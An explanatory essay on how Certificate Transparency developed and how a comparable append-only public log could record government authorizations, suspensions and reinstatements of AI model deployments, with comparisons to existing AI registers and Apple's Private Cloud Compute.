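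In 2017 Google and Mozilla announced that they would gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert. By the end of 2018 Chrome no longer trusted Symantec's old system. The logs let outsiders check what Symantec said about its own mistakes, though they did not decide the penalty. In the DigiNotar case, investigators could not even establish how many false certificates there were.

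The general requirement came six months later than Google had planned, and went smoothly. In the week ending September 2, 2018, Chrome required logging for 42.6% of encrypted connections, and 99.5% of those complied.

Firefox did not enforce logging until 2025, ten years after Chrome's first rule, according to *Certificate Transparency* on MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers. Firefox's developers had an experimental version by 2018 but could not turn it on because it slowed the browser down. Laurie had argued that browsers that check for logging give "herd immunity" to those that don't. This holds for careless CAs, which log everything because Chrome requires it, but not for an attacker who picks victims by their browser. Until 2025, such an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against Firefox users without Chrome ever encountering it.

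### Why logging spread and status checking did not

The logs' promises to record a certificate arrive inside the certificate itself, so the browser can check them without a live query. An attacker on the network therefore has no query to block, and a log outage does not affect certificates already issued. This lets Chrome fail closed, rejecting certificates that lack valid promises, without causing outages. In 2018, checking the promises took Chrome a median of 1.1 milliseconds, far less than a live status query.

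But that can't be the whole explanation, because stapling also removed the browser's query and most sites never adopted it. Each website's operator had to decide to use stapling, whereas with logging, a few dozen CAs could change their software and their customers' next certificates would contain the promises. Stark and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons for the low error rate.

CAs had little reason to log certificates voluntarily. As Educated Guesswork points out, logging did not make a CA's customers safer, because an attacker could still try to trick a different CA into issuing a false certificate for the same site. Google had to force the change, and it could do so only once most certificates were in the logs. If Chrome had rejected half the web in 2013, people would have changed browsers. The gradual schedule made Google's threat to reject unlogged certificates believable.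 Large companies also helped. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, about 42% of those that already complied in January 2018 did so because Cloudflare logged certificates for the sites it served, without any browser requiring it.

Even in 2018, logging errors posed a risk to Google. Users who saw one clicked past the warning 49% of the time, compared with 28% for certificate errors in general. Some people on Chrome's help forum said they had switched to another browser. If the errors had been frequent, users would have learned to ignore the warnings and Google would have lost customers.

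Enforcement is also automatic. Chrome's policy does not treat issuing an unlogged certificate as misconduct, but the certificate doesn't work in Chrome, and customers complain to the CA the same day. Nobody has to investigate the CA, consider its explanations or decide on a penalty, all of which slowed the response to late revocations. An attacker can benefit from blocking a status check, but not from withholding the logs' promises, because a browser that finds no promises refuses to connect.

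Google had considered other responses to DigiNotar, which Laurie rejected for similar reasons. Extending Chrome's built-in list to every site would have locked out owners who lost their keys. Browsers could have queried services that collect certificates from around the internet to check whether others had seen the same one, but users would have had to wait for the result. A third plan relied on signed records in the domain name system, which at least 4% of users' connections could not deliver.

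Each copy of Chrome is designed to stop requiring promises if it has not received a new list of approved logs for 70 days, because it would otherwise reject certificates that rely on newer logs. To exploit this gap, an attacker would have to block updates for that long.

Certificate Transparency takes some privacy away from site owners, since anyone can read the domain names in a log. A company that requests a certificate for an unannounced product's website may reveal the product. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, documentation from the open-source project behind Chrome, says that no proposal for hiding names protected private sites without also helping attackers. To keep specific names out of the logs, a company can get one certificate that covers all the names under its domain, or use unlogged certificates on computers it manages.

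### Logged and still unnoticed

A log can reveal a false certificate but can't prevent a CA from issuing one. If Chrome's current rules had applied in 2011, DigiNotar's attackers would have had to submit the false Google certificate to logs before Chrome would accept it. Google could then have seen it by about July 11, more than three weeks before the heavy interception began. But a quicker attacker could have finished using the certificate within the 24 hours that logs have to publish it. Even after seeing the certificate, Google would have had to get DigiNotar to revoke it and browsers to act on the revocation.

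Certificate Transparency works only if someone reads the log entries. In September 2025, an outside researcher pointed out that Fina, a Croatian CA, had issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare uses that internet address for a service that looks up the addresses of websites, and anyone who could impersonate the service might learn which sites people visit or send them to false ones. The certificates were in the public logs, the oldest since early 2024. Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* notes that Cloudflare admitted its alerts had missed them.

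Cloudflare runs a transparency log, so it was about as well placed as any company to notice the certificates. A small business that has never heard of the logs is much less likely to notice. The harm was probably limited because Microsoft's was the only major root program that trusted Fina. That trust exposed Microsoft's Edge browser and some other Windows software. But the promises in those certificates were valid, and a browser can't determine from a promise whether anyone has read the log entry.

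Even so, public logs have exposed many mistakes. According to Chromium's documentation, the logs revealed problems at a large number of CAs, many of which had been unaware of them. Careless CAs don't try to hide their mistakes, and researchers can search every logged certificate for a given error without knowing which CA made it. Fewer people can spot a false certificate used in a targeted attack, since only the site's owner may know that it is false.

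### Logging revocations too

The logs record that a CA issued a certificate but not whether the CA later revoked it. A dishonest CA could therefore tell most people that a certificate is revoked and tell a chosen victim that it is still good. Laurie suggests "revocation transparency", which would give everyone answers from one public record.

An ordinary hash tree can prove that a certificate is in a log of revocations but can't easily prove that one is missing, which the owner of a good certificate needs to show. Laurie and Kasper solved this with a sparse Merkle tree, which has a place for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit hashes. The bits of a certificate's hash, read as left and right turns, lead to its place. That place holds a mark if the CA has revoked the certificate and is otherwise empty.

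The full tree is too large to store, but almost all of it is empty, and empty branches of the same size have the same hash, so a computer can calculate those hashes once and reuse them. If ten million places have marks, a proof that a certificate's place is empty needs about 23 or 24 hashes specific to that tree, since 2²³ is about eight million. The person checking the proof can calculate the other 230 or so. If the CA signed the root, people could compare roots to find out whether they had all received the same answers.

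CTng, an academic redesign of Certificate Transparency, would distribute both certificates and revocations through a group of monitors. The monitors would compare what each log and CA had sent them, and sign an update only if they had all received the same one. If at most eight monitors are dishonest, a browser that requires nine signatures always has at least one from an honest monitor. The design would also deal with split views without browsers having to gossip. Monitoring, which is now voluntary, would become a service that the whole web depended on.

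No major browser requires either system. Both would make it harder for a CA to lie about a revocation, but neither would affect a CA that refused to revoke or a browser that didn't check. The more common problem was that revocations that CAs had honestly reported never reached browsers, and sending them to browsers in advance dealt with that.

### Failed logs and cheaper ones

Running a log is hard because its operator can't correct mistakes. In August 2023, a flipped bit in one entry made a DigiCert log unusable because the signed record no longer matched its contents. Repairing it would have meant changing the log's history. That November, an outage at Cloudflare kept thousands of certificates out of its log past the 24-hour deadline. Google's logs have also missed the deadline.

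These log failures have little effect on websites. Every certificate carries at least two promises from logs, and Chrome still counts a promise that a log signed before it was retired, as long as another comes from a log in good standing. The greater danger is that running a log becomes so demanding that only a few large companies run one.

A newer log design makes the work easier by publishing the tree as fixed files called tiles. Monitors download the tiles they need and calculate proofs themselves, whereas in older logs a server calculates a fresh answer to each request for a proof. A full tile holds 256 hashes, which cover eight levels of the tree, so a proof for one certificate among a billion needs only four tiles. A full tile never changes, so ordinary web servers can store and deliver copies cheaply. transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs* argues that the savings outweigh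 the cost of switching. Google's *Certificate Transparency* policy for log operators now accepts this design.

### Building the log into the certificate

Merkle Tree Certificates would go further by making logging part of issuing a certificate. They are proposed mainly because quantum computers could eventually forge today's signatures, and the replacement signatures are much larger. A current signature can be as small as 64 bytes, according to a draft standard from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. One leading replacement, ML-DSA-44, takes 2,420 bytes. A certificate with two promises usually involves at least four signatures, including the one on the issuing CA's own certificate, so the total would grow from 256 bytes to almost 10,000 for every new connection.

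In the new design, the CA adds a batch of certificates to its own hash tree and signs the root once. Each site then presents an inclusion proof in place of the separate signatures. For a batch of eight million certificates, the proof takes 23 hashes, or 736 bytes. This short form works only if the browser already has the signed root, so browsers need regular updates, and sites need a longer version for browsers that have fallen behind.

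The change would also remove the need to trust a promise that a certificate will be logged. The CA can't produce the proof until the certificate is in the tree, so any certificate that works is already in the log. *From Chains to Trees*, a post on Unmitigated Risk by the security engineer Ryan Hurst, describes this as closing "a decade-old compromise in Certificate Transparency". CAs once found it unacceptable to wait for a batch, but the delay matters less now that software renews most certificates well before they expire.

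Each CA would keep its own log, so a dishonest CA could still try to show victims a separate tree. To counter this, the draft adds signatures from outside organizations that check the log and may keep copies of it. A CA would then need their cooperation to maintain two versions, much as it needs the cooperation of two log operators today. Google and Cloudflare are working on the design for Chrome. Zeltser expected the first quantum-resistant certificates in 2026 but doubted that browsers would widely trust them before 2027.

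## What a public log of AI deployments could prove

When the US government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the public could read the order only because someone leaked it. An entry in a public log would have shown who issued the order, when it took effect and when it ended. Several governments keep or plan lists of AI systems, but none is a log of that kind.

### Registers and logs

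A register is a database that its keeper can edit. This lets a clerk correct a company's address when it moves, but it also makes the register poor evidence of what happened. If an agency changes a model's status from "in service" to "suspended" and back a week later, someone who looks the model up the following month sees only "in service". The agency could keep a history of changes, but it could edit that too.

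The keeper of a transparency log is allowed only to add entries. If the keeper alters an old one, anyone who saved an earlier root of the log's hash tree can prove it. A suspension and a reinstatement would each get a permanent entry.

An agency could have both a log and a register, because software can build the register from the log by taking the latest entry for each model. Anyone with a copy of the log can check the register.

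### The registers so far

| Register | What it holds | What the public can see | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | High-risk AI systems, with their providers and purposes | Most entries, but not those on policing, migration and border control | Status can be "no longer on the market" or "recalled" |
| China's filings | AI services that could influence public opinion | Lists of completed filings | The lists mainly announce new filings |
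| New York's registration | Large developers of frontier models | The safety frameworks that developers must publish | Covers companies, not individual models |
| 2024 registry proposal | Frontier models, with their size, training and test results | Whether a model is registered | None among the main fields |

The EU database comes closest to recording withdrawals. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the information that providers must submit. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this includes the system's status and, for any certificate from an outside assessor, its number, its expiry date and a scan. A European Parliament summary describes the July 2026 amendments as streamlining the required content.

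The status field has no value for "suspended". An assessor that suspends a certificate must tell the national authority that supervises it, but the provider maintains the database entry. Until the provider updates that entry, a visitor could find a scan of a suspended certificate with an expiry date years ahead. The Act requires more information about interrupted tests than about interrupted deployments. A provider that registers a test in real-world conditions must give the test a unique number and report any suspension.

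The database will probably hold little before the postponed high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that even after that, providers can keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market beforehand, with no additional obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Some older systems may therefore never appear in the database. A general-purpose model such as Fable 5 wouldn't appear either, unless someone built it into a high-risk system.

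China's system began in 2021 with rules on recommendation algorithms. According to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), providers had ten days after launch to file their name, the field in which they used the algorithm, and a self-assessment. The published lists of completed filings don't reliably show whether officials have since suspended a service.

New York has opened registration for large developers under its RAISE Act. Because the state registers companies, Anthropic's registration would presumably stay the same if a regulator suspended one of its models.

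McKernon and colleagues propose a national registry of frontier models. Developers would register each model before deployment, describe its training, security and test results, and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Officials could read the full entries, while the public could only look up whether a model was registered. The proposal deliberately includes no license or safety standard, so there would be no permission to revoke.

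The paper's proposal includes a certificate and a visible stamp for registered models, which the paper compares to the padlock that browsers show for secure websites. The stamp could mislead buyers, since a developer could earn it by truthfully reporting that its model had failed every safety test. A printed stamp would also look the same after a recall.

### Sigstore's log of signed models

Sigstore, a system for signing software and AI models, records signatures in a transparency log called Rekor. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that the log protects users from versions targeted at them. Suppose an attacker takes over a developer's account and gives one hospital an altered model. If the hospital accepts only logged signatures, the attacker has to log a signature for the altered model, where the real developer can see it.

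The developer has to monitor the log, though. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes rekor-monitor, a tool that alerts software maintainers when someone signs a release in their name. Like monitoring on the web, it works because maintainers know which releases are genuine.

Rekor is less useful to a regulator because its entries record who signed a model and when, but not whether anyone authorized its use.

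### Phones that refuse unlogged servers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the closest working parallel to a browser that rejects unlogged certificates. An iPhone handles simple AI tasks itself and sends harder ones, such as summarizing an email, to these servers. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, it works as follows:

1. Apple prepares a new version of the server software and adds its measurements, which are hashes of all the code, to a public transparency log.
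2. Apple publishes the software itself for researchers to inspect, within 90 days at most.
3. When a server starts, its hardware allows only code that Apple has signed, and produces an attestation that covers all of it.
4. A phone with a request receives details of a few servers that are probably free, and checks their attestations against the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers with logged software can read it.
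6. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes it.

If no server matches the log, the phone sends nothing. The user doesn't have to check anything or even know that the log exists.

Apple could introduce this without persuading anyone else, because it makes the phones, writes the server software and approves each version. On the web, the CA, the log operators and the browser maker are usually different organizations. An AI regulator would have to persuade or compel other companies to act on its log.

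Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* suggests that this is possible. It announces that some of the servers will run in Google's data centers, on Nvidia chips. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware involved, and Apple's devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Google has therefore agreed to run machines on which another company decides what software users' devices will trust. But Google gains a large customer from this arrangement, whereas a regulator would be asking it to turn customers away.

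### What the log doesn't show about behavior

Apple's software is hard for outsiders to inspect. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Apple publishes the finished programs but only part of the source code, and that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from source to check that the two match.

The researchers also tested the live service by altering the tokens that a phone sends to prove it may use the servers. Apple's published source code checks the signature on one of these tokens, but the servers accepted that token even after the researchers had overwritten its signature with zeros. Someone who had only read the source code would therefore have been wrong about what the servers did. The phone still needed a second, valid token, so the flaw did not open the service to everyone.

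Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small simulation to show how far a logged program could depart from what users expect. They wrote and logged two programs for processing photographs. Both passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs. One of them also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could almost perfectly reconstruct the small version of the photograph it had processed. They ran the programs on their own machines and don't suggest that Apple does this.

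A log of AI authorizations would have the same limit. It could show that a hospital was using the approved model with the approved filter, but not that the filter worked.

Logging more of the system helps somewhat. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a service whose software anyone can rebuild from open source code. The rules on how the service may process people's data are also in a public log, and devices check that the rules are there before sending anything. An AI authority could log the conditions attached to a model along with its hash. But developers of closed models are unlikely to publish their source code, so outsiders would have to rely on inspectors to compare it with the running system.

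### One model, four entries

Suppose an invented company, Northlake, offers a hosted model called Heron, and a national authority logs its decisions about it during 2027. (The hashes are shortened.)

| Field | Entry 101 | Entry 137 | Entry 152 | Entry 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Authorized | Modified | Suspended | Reinstated |
| Time | March 1, 09:00 | April 12, 09:00 | May 3, 18:00 | May 15, 18:00 |
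| Identifier | HERON-1, weights 4f2a, filter 91c0 | HERON-1, weights 4f2a, filter b7d3 | HERON-1, all versions | HERON-1, weights 4f2a, filter e85a |
| Issuer | National AI authority | National AI authority | National AI authority | National AI authority |
| Scope | Public use through Northlake and one cloud platform | Unchanged | All public use | Public use through Northlake only |
| Conditions | Filter stays on | Unchanged | Service stops by 20:00 | Filter stays on; model may not run code |
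| Expiry | August 28 | August 28 | June 2, unless extended | August 28 |
| Reason code | Passed assessment | Safeguard replaced | Safeguard bypassed | Repair tested |
| Evidence hash | c19e | 07ab | d4f6 | 52b8 |

The last row lets the authority commit to confidential evidence without publishing it. The authority picks a long random number *r* and publishes

evidence hash = H(*r*, evidence)

If a court later asks for the evidence, the authority hands over the documents and *r*, and the court recalculates the hash. A match proves that nobody has changed the documents since the authority made the entry. Without the random number *r*, if the evidence were a one-page form marked "pass" or "fail", anyone could find out the result by hashing both versions and seeing which one matched.

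On March 1, an outsider can verify that the authority approved Heron for public use until August 28. The weights and test results stay hidden. The outsider also can't tell whether Northlake's servers run the weights with hash 4f2a unless Northlake provides attestation.

The April entry shows that Northlake replaced the filter and kept the same weights. It doesn't show whether the new filter is better. Researchers could compare Heron's answers before and after April 12, the date recorded in the log.

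After the suspension, anyone with an account can send Heron a request at 20:01 on May 3 and see whether it responds. Customers know who gave the order, roughly why, and when it expires unless extended, but not how the bypass works, whether the evidence is convincing, or whether Northlake's staff are still using the model.

The final entry shows that the suspension lasted 12 days, that Heron came back with a third filter and tighter conditions, and that the cloud platform is no longer allowed to offer it. If the authority later denied that it had ever suspended Heron, its own signature would show that it had.

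Like a revoked web certificate, entry 101 remains genuine during the suspension. On May 10 the cloud platform could still show the entry to a customer as proof of approval, so the customer has to check the log for later entries. That is easy if the log is small enough to copy in full. A log of 500 authorized models, with 20 one-kilobyte entries a year for each, would grow by about 10 megabytes a year.

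A more serious problem is an order that never reaches the log. An official could telephone Northlake and ask it to withdraw Heron quietly, and the log's latest entry would still be 137. CAs log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, but neither the official nor Northlake has a similar reason to log a suspension. A law could create such a reason by making any order lapse unless the authority logs it within a day. Officials could still make informal requests, but a company that disliked one could refuse to act until the order appeared in the log.

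### Who would notice a false entry

A bank can recognize a false certificate at once because it knows what it requested, and it has good reason to report it. Northlake could do the same if someone forged an authorization in its name. But forged entries are probably a small part of the danger. The larger risk is a genuine entry that wrongly records Heron as having passed its assessment. Northlake benefits from that entry and the authority wrote it, so neither is likely to report it.

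transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks that the operator is running a log correctly from checks that its entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do some of the checks and believe they have done them all. For an AI log, software could do the first kind. The second would require people who can judge a model.

Several groups could each do part of this. Independent testers could try the dangerous tasks that Heron supposedly can't do. Rival developers have the skill and a motive, but that motive makes their complaints less credible. Northlake's employees know whether the company ran the tests it reported. Auditors with access to the confidential evidence could check whether it supports the decision.

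None of these groups can check every model, but a public log would let them choose which ones to examine. Suppose the log lists 200 authorizations, five of which rest on false evidence, and auditors re-examine 20 at random each year. Each year, they have about a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five. With a confidential register, the authority could leave the embarrassing cases off the list it gave them.

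### Deployments missing from the log

A website must present a certificate to the browser to use it, so the browser can check every certificate it relies on. Deploying an AI model involves no similar step.

An unlogged model is fairly easy to find if it is sold publicly, because the company has to tell customers what it is selling and anyone can check that name against the log. A company that ran an unlogged model under a logged name would be harder to catch, and outsiders would need attestation or statistical tests of the model's answers.

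A company's internal use of an AI system may leave no public trace. The EU AI Act covers some of this use, because its definition of putting a system into service includes a provider's own use. An in-house tool for screening job applicants could therefore belong in the EU database. But the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release, or to systems used only for military, defense or national security. A developer using an unreleased model to write code for its next model could reasonably argue that this counts as development.

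If a law required companies to log internal use, employees and inspectors would be the main people able to report an omission. The log would help them because they would only have to determine whether the company was using a model that had no entry, not whether the model was dangerous.

### Who would turn an unlogged model away

McKernon and colleagues would give this job mainly to business customers. Companies that use frontier models, or sell products containing them, would have to check that the models were registered and would face fines if they didn't. Individual users would mostly be left alone in practice, because prosecuting them would waste public money. McKernon and colleagues suggest starting these duties 6 to 12 months after the registry opens. The delay would serve the same purpose as Chrome's gradual introduction of compulsory logging, since customers who had to refuse unregistered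 models on the first day would have almost nothing to buy.

However, the proposal would require registration only for models above certain thresholds, such as the amount of computing used in training. A bank that finds no entry for a model can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model is exempt. The registry would keep the relevant figures confidential, so the bank would have to rely on what the developer told it.

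EU lawmakers nearly created a similar gap, but The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that the provisional deal restored a duty to register systems that fall in a high-risk field but that the provider considers exempt. Under the 2024 text, such an entry gives the provider's grounds for the exemption. An AI log could also list exempt systems and the grounds for each exemption, so that a missing entry would always be a reason to refuse.

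Even a careful customer could check only the name of a hosted model. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon Bedrock gives customers attested access to the models they sell, and that Anthropic and OpenAI document no such service. The hardware needed for attestation is already in commercial use, and the paper estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. Until companies offer attestation, software can't refuse an unlogged model the way an iPhone refuses an unlogged server.

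Voluntary checks would probably work as poorly as voluntary signing has. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that the main site for sharing Python software dropped its signing feature because few developers used it and nobody could verify many of the signatures.

### Keeping secrets in a public log

McKernon and colleagues make a reasonable case for keeping most of a registry confidential. Test results could show attackers which models are worth misusing, technical details could help competitors, and publicity could encourage developers to race one another. They also list less public scrutiny as an advantage, because it would make a registry quicker to set up. For revocation, less scrutiny is a drawback, because scrutiny discourages spite and favoritism.

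An authority could keep most of these secrets and still publish the existence, duration and outcome of every review. Without this information, outsiders can't tell how many models the US government has reviewed under its unpublished framework or how long the reviews took.

There are good reasons to keep test questions classified, and a log entry would not reveal them by recording that a review began on March 1 and ended on March 20 with an approval. The dates would reveal a little more if officials reviewed very few models and one review took far longer than the rest, because readers would guess that something had gone wrong, which customers would have good reason to want to know.

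Protecting trade secrets is a better reason to delay publishing a log entry than to keep it secret permanently. Competitors would learn from an entry that an unreleased model exists. The authority could instead publish only a date and a hash at first, then publish the full entry when the model is released or after a fixed period. Apple already takes this approach with new software, logging its measurements immediately and publishing the software up to 90 days later.

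Sealed entries need a deadline for unsealing, or officials could leave the awkward ones sealed forever. If the limit is 90 days, anyone can count the older entries that are still sealed. The authority would have to explain those, even though outsiders couldn't see what was in them.

Undisclosed flaws are the hardest case. Attackers who see the reason code "safeguard bypassed" learn that a bypass exists. They can't use it on Heron while Heron is offline, but another model with a similar filter may have the same weakness. The authority could log the suspension immediately with a broader code, such as "security", and give the specific reason once the affected developers have repaired their filters. Hiding the suspension itself would achieve little, because customers would notice within minutes that Heron had stopped responding.

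If the authority arranges its documents in a hash tree and commits to the root, it can show a court one test report in a later dispute without revealing the others. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest a more advanced version for training data, which would let a developer prove whether a particular book was in the data it had committed to without revealing anything else about that data. But the developer could still have trained on something it left out of the commitment.

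Secrecy also hinders testing, since a developer doesn't want to hand over its weights and a government doesn't want to hand over its questions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running the test inside a secure enclave, the protected hardware that attestation relies on. Before sending anything, each side checks the enclave's attestation report. The report must include a random number that the side has just chosen, so that nobody can substitute an old report. The enclave then receives the weights and the questions, and neither side sees what the other sent.

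The authority could log the hash of the testing software along with the result. If the enclave also measured the weights and signed the result, an outsider could verify that this software had tested the model named in the entry. Someone with clearance to read the questions would still have to judge whether the test was hard enough.
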